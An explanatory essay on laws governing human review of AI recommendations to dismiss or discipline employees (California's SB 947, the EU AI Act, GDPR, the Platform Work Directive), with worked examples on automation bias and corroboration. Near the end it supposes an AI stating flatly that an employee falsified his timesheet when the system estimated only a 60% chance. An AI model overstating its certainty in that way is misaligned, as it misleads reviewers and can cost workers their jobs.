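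An employer that relied primarily on a system must tell the employee so in writing and confirm that a person corroborated the output. The employee can then ask for a description of the data about him that the system used, but the employer doesn't have to tell him what that person checked. The June version of the bill would have let him see the output and any corroborating evidence (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 947*, 2026).

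The law covers systems that produce "simplified output, including a score, classification, or recommendation". A chatbot's advice to dismiss someone is a recommendation, so the law may well cover it, although an employer could argue that a long conversation isn't "simplified".

SB 947 does not cover hiring. According to the National Law Review, an earlier bill, SB 7, would have covered hiring and nearly all other employment decisions, protected independent contractors, and usually required employers to give notice before using a system. Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. He objected that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools", and that its limits on customer ratings could stop employers from rewarding good workers. HR Dive reported that he expected upcoming state privacy rules to address some of the other issues.

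Lawmakers narrowed SB 947 further before passing it. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that they replaced "worker" with "employee", which seems to leave out independent contractors, and removed a provision that would have let workers sue for damages. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors will enforce the law instead.

The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper check costs $50 of a manager's time, the penalty alone makes checking worthwhile only if the employer expects to be penalized for more than one in ten skipped checks. Prosecutors can also seek punitive damages and legal fees, which may worry employers more.

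### When does an employer rely "primarily" on software?

The law doesn't define "primarily", and this gap is likely to lead to litigation, according to a legal analysis in the National Law Review. Suppose a manager reads an employee's file, sees a recommendation to dismiss him, and agrees. She might have dismissed him anyway, or she might have decided because of the recommendation. She may not know which, and her employer may have no record of what she thought before she saw the recommendation.

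Under SB 947, once someone shows that an employer used a system to make a decision, the employer must prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules on review and notice. However, this clause refers to "a disciplinary or deactivation decision", while other parts of the law refer to termination. "Deactivation" looks like a remnant of an earlier draft, but an employer might argue that the burden of proof doesn't shift in dismissal cases.

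An employer's best evidence that a manager made the decision herself might be a dated note of her view, written before she saw the software's output. The law could therefore encourage managers to judge cases first, even though it doesn't require this. An easier defence would be a form on which every manager ticks a box to confirm that the software was only one factor. A manager may tick it sincerely and still be wrong, because people can rely heavily on a system they say they distrust.

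An employer that concludes it did not rely primarily on a system also has no duty to notify the employee. The people suing Meta have struggled to find out how the company chose them for layoff. This law would help a similar group only if their employer accepted that it had based its choices mainly on software.

### Will a reviewer look for mistakes or for support?

Corroborating a claim usually means finding evidence that supports it. A manager who has to corroborate a dismissal therefore starts with a conclusion to defend, and may search the file for reasons to dismiss rather than judge the case independently. This is an inference about how people are likely to read the instruction, not an experimental finding, but it is consistent with the Spanish experiment in which people judged a defendant less accurately if they had already seen an AI's wrong assessment.

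A simplified example shows how much the difference could matter. Suppose software recommends 100 dismissals, 80 of them justified, and each file contains five other pieces of evidence, such as a performance review or a colleague's statement. Each piece has a 70% chance of pointing towards dismissal if the dismissal is justified, and a 30% chance if it isn't. If the pieces are independent of one another, the chance that at least one of them supports dismissal is:

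chance of finding some support = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Here q is the chance that each piece points towards dismissal, and n is the number of pieces. For an unjustified dismissal, the result is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. The table compares a reviewer who approves a dismissal if any piece supports it with one who requires support from at least three of the five.

| Reviewer's approach | Justified dismissals approved (of 80) | Unjustified dismissals approved (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
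|---|---|---|---|
| Looks for any support | 80 | 17 | 83 |
| Weighs all the evidence | 67 | 3 | 84 |

The two approaches produce about the same number of correct decisions, but very different mistakes. When reviewers look for any support, 17 people unfairly lose their jobs. Weighing all the evidence reduces that to three, but the employer keeps 13 people it had good reason to dismiss. A law meant to protect employees should favour weighing all the evidence, yet a reviewer could reasonably describe either approach as corroboration.

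Defenders of the law can rightly reply that corroboration brings in personnel files and witnesses, which the software may never have used. In the Dutch experiment on dismissing teachers, most people followed the written evaluations rather than the scores.

But the reviewer doesn't have to consult such evidence, because the law also lets her use the data behind the output. In Ben's case, she could have checked the output against the attendance system and accepted the same mistake about his approved leave. The June version of the bill required an "independent investigation", but the final law omits those words and doesn't require the reviewer to be someone other than the manager who made the decision.

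More evidence won't help if the reviewer is only looking for support. With ten pieces in the file instead of five, her chance of finding some support for an unjustified dismissal rises from 83% to 97%.

A coalition that included the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the June version would burden businesses of all sizes and that "any misstep would lead to costly litigation". The time needed to check dismissals seems modest. A company that spent half an hour on each of 200 dismissals a year would need 100 hours. The burden could be much greater for an employer that uses software to issue thousands of minor warnings, because the law also covers discipline.

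The coalition also feared that the bill would discourage the use of tools that could reduce bias. This concern is reasonable, because SB 947 doesn't require a manager to corroborate a dismissal based on a hunch. If the software's assessments are better than hers, an employer that stops using it to avoid the paperwork may treat its employees less fairly.

### Is it enough to make managers aware of automation bias?

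Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. It requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively and "remain aware" that they may rely on the output automatically or too much. The Act treats software for recruitment, promotion and dismissal as high-risk, so unlike SB 947 it covers hiring. The EU has postponed the duties for such software until 2 December 2027.

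In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) question whether the duty falls on the right company. The provider controls the software's interface and instructions, but the employer controls managers' workload and training, which also affect automation bias. Article 26 requires employers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them, but it doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts could still read it as requiring employers to make overseers aware of the problem.

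Laux and Ruschemeier also worry that providers will treat Article 14 as a duty to display a notice. A notice might make little difference in hiring, since warnings had no clear benefit in either *Check the box!* or the Joint Research Centre's experiment. They would instead interpret Article 14 as requiring measures that actually reduce automation bias, and they suggest that the Act's technical standards refer to the latest research on what works.

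Stronger measures could make managers too sceptical. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a provider worried about breaking Article 14 has a reason to design software that encourages managers to reject its advice. They also think lawmakers may have decided to tolerate human errors to keep people in charge. That is a defensible view of who should decide, but it doesn't help an applicant who misses out on a job because a manager wrongly overruled the software.

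Some software could be exempt from Article 14 if its provider decides that it poses no significant risk, for example because it only checks an assessment a person has already made. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may over-rely on such software too. But the Act doesn't allow this exemption for systems that profile people, which probably include most software that scores employees.

### How could an employee prove that a manager over-relied on an AI?

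If a manager dismisses an employee after an AI recommends it, the employee would have to know what an unbiased reviewer would have decided to show that automation bias led to the dismissal. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this is often difficult or impossible. A single decision rarely reveals bias, because the manager might have made the same mistake without the AI. Experimenters can detect bias by comparing many people's decisions with and without AI advice, but repeating a company's decisions this way would probably be too slow and expensive.

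Even a good experiment might not settle one employee's case. Suppose many managers review the file of someone who does not deserve dismissal. Without an AI, 25% of them dismiss him, and with an AI that wrongly recommends dismissal, 75% do. If the wrong advice never leads a manager to keep someone she would otherwise have dismissed, then:

share of these dismissals due to the AI = (0.75 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 67%

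So if a manager dismissed the employee after seeing the AI's advice, there is a two-thirds chance that the advice caused the dismissal. A court that decides on the balance of probabilities might accept that, but it will seldom have such figures.

The calculation also assumes that the dismissal was unjustified, which the employer will probably dispute. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from research on hiring, in which a provider states that the selection rate for any group should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the software shortlists four men and three women for interviews. The women's rate (30%) is 75% of the men's (40%), so the shortlist fails the provider's test. But if there are only seven interviews, four and three is the most even split possible. A manager who accepts the shortlist may be deferring to the software, or she may have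 sensibly concluded that the ratio means little with so few people.

Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that, for now, expert testimony is the only viable way to prove automation bias. An expert could examine the instructions a manager received and the time she spent on each case. If she approved 40 dismissals in 20 minutes, that would be strong evidence that she hadn't read the files properly, but it wouldn't show which of the 40 people should have kept their jobs.

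SB 947 avoids much of this difficulty because the employer only has to show that it followed the required steps, and nobody has to prove what influenced the manager. That may make the law easier to enforce than Article 14. But a completed review form is much easier to produce than evidence of careful thought, so the law may not make reviews much better.

### Can a decision count as automated if a person made it?

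Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract, but the company must then usually let the person ask for human intervention and contest the decision. A company could easily avoid the article if a single click from an employee counted as human involvement. In the case against Uber, the Amsterdam appeal court refused to accept such symbolic involvement as sufficient.

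The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit-rating company SCHUFA. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. Laux and Ruschemeier read the ruling as applying even when the person making the final decision has real power to decide otherwise. They therefore think an employer could follow the AI Act's oversight rules and still make an automated decision under the GDPR.

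This test may help employees more than a rule about automation bias would, because they need to show only how much the outcome depended on the score, not what an unbiased reviewer would have decided. But it measures whether a manager deferred to the system, not whether she relied on it too much. Her decision could count as automated if she follows an accurate system for good reasons, but not if she wrongly overrules it. The ruling also concerned a score that one company supplied to another, so it is less clear how it applies to an employer that scores its own staff.

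The Platform Work Directive has more specific rules for people who work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo. Only a person can suspend or dismiss them, and they can contest significant decisions and ask for a person to review them. Platforms must give the people who oversee the software the authority to override it, and can't punish them for doing so. Without this protection, a reviewer who fears for her job may approve a decision she knows is wrong, and awareness of automation bias can't solve that problem.

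The Directive also presumes that people are employees if the platform directs and controls their work. The platform then has to prove otherwise (The Legal 500, *The EU Platform Work Directive*, 2026).

Most workers can't yet benefit from these rights. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) estimates that 43 million people in the EU do such work, but most governments missed the deadline for writing the Directive into national law. 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026) reports that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met it. The European Commission can take the others to court, and the court could fine them. Until a country adopts the rules, couriers there generally can't enforce the Directive against a private company, although they can still use the GDPR, as Uber's drivers did.

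### Do any of these laws regulate how an AI sounds?

None of these provisions limits how certain or compassionate an AI can sound to a manager. Some new rules mention emotions, but they concern software that analyses people's feelings. California's AB 1883, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, bars employers from using AI surveillance tools to infer someone's emotional state. The Platform Work Directive bars platforms from processing data about workers' emotional or psychological state. Neither rule would apply to an AI merely because it expressed sympathy to a manager facing a hard decision.

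SB 947 comes closest to regulating tone, because an employer can't base a dismissal on output that the reviewer finds misleading. Suppose an AI states flatly that an employee falsified his timesheet, when the system had estimated only a 60% chance that he did. A reviewer could fairly call that misleading, but she probably won't if the confident wording has already persuaded her.

Article 14 of the AI Act might affect the AI's tone indirectly, since the provider controls how the system presents its advice. If courts adopt Laux and Ruschemeier's interpretation, a provider might have to change wording that makes managers over-rely on the system. A rule requiring more hedging could backfire if the AI hedged its sound recommendations as much as its mistaken ones.

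A better rule would require providers to vary the wording of recommendations and test how often managers follow the right and wrong ones. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias could be the "gold standard", but they doubt that lawmakers would impose the cost on every high-risk system.
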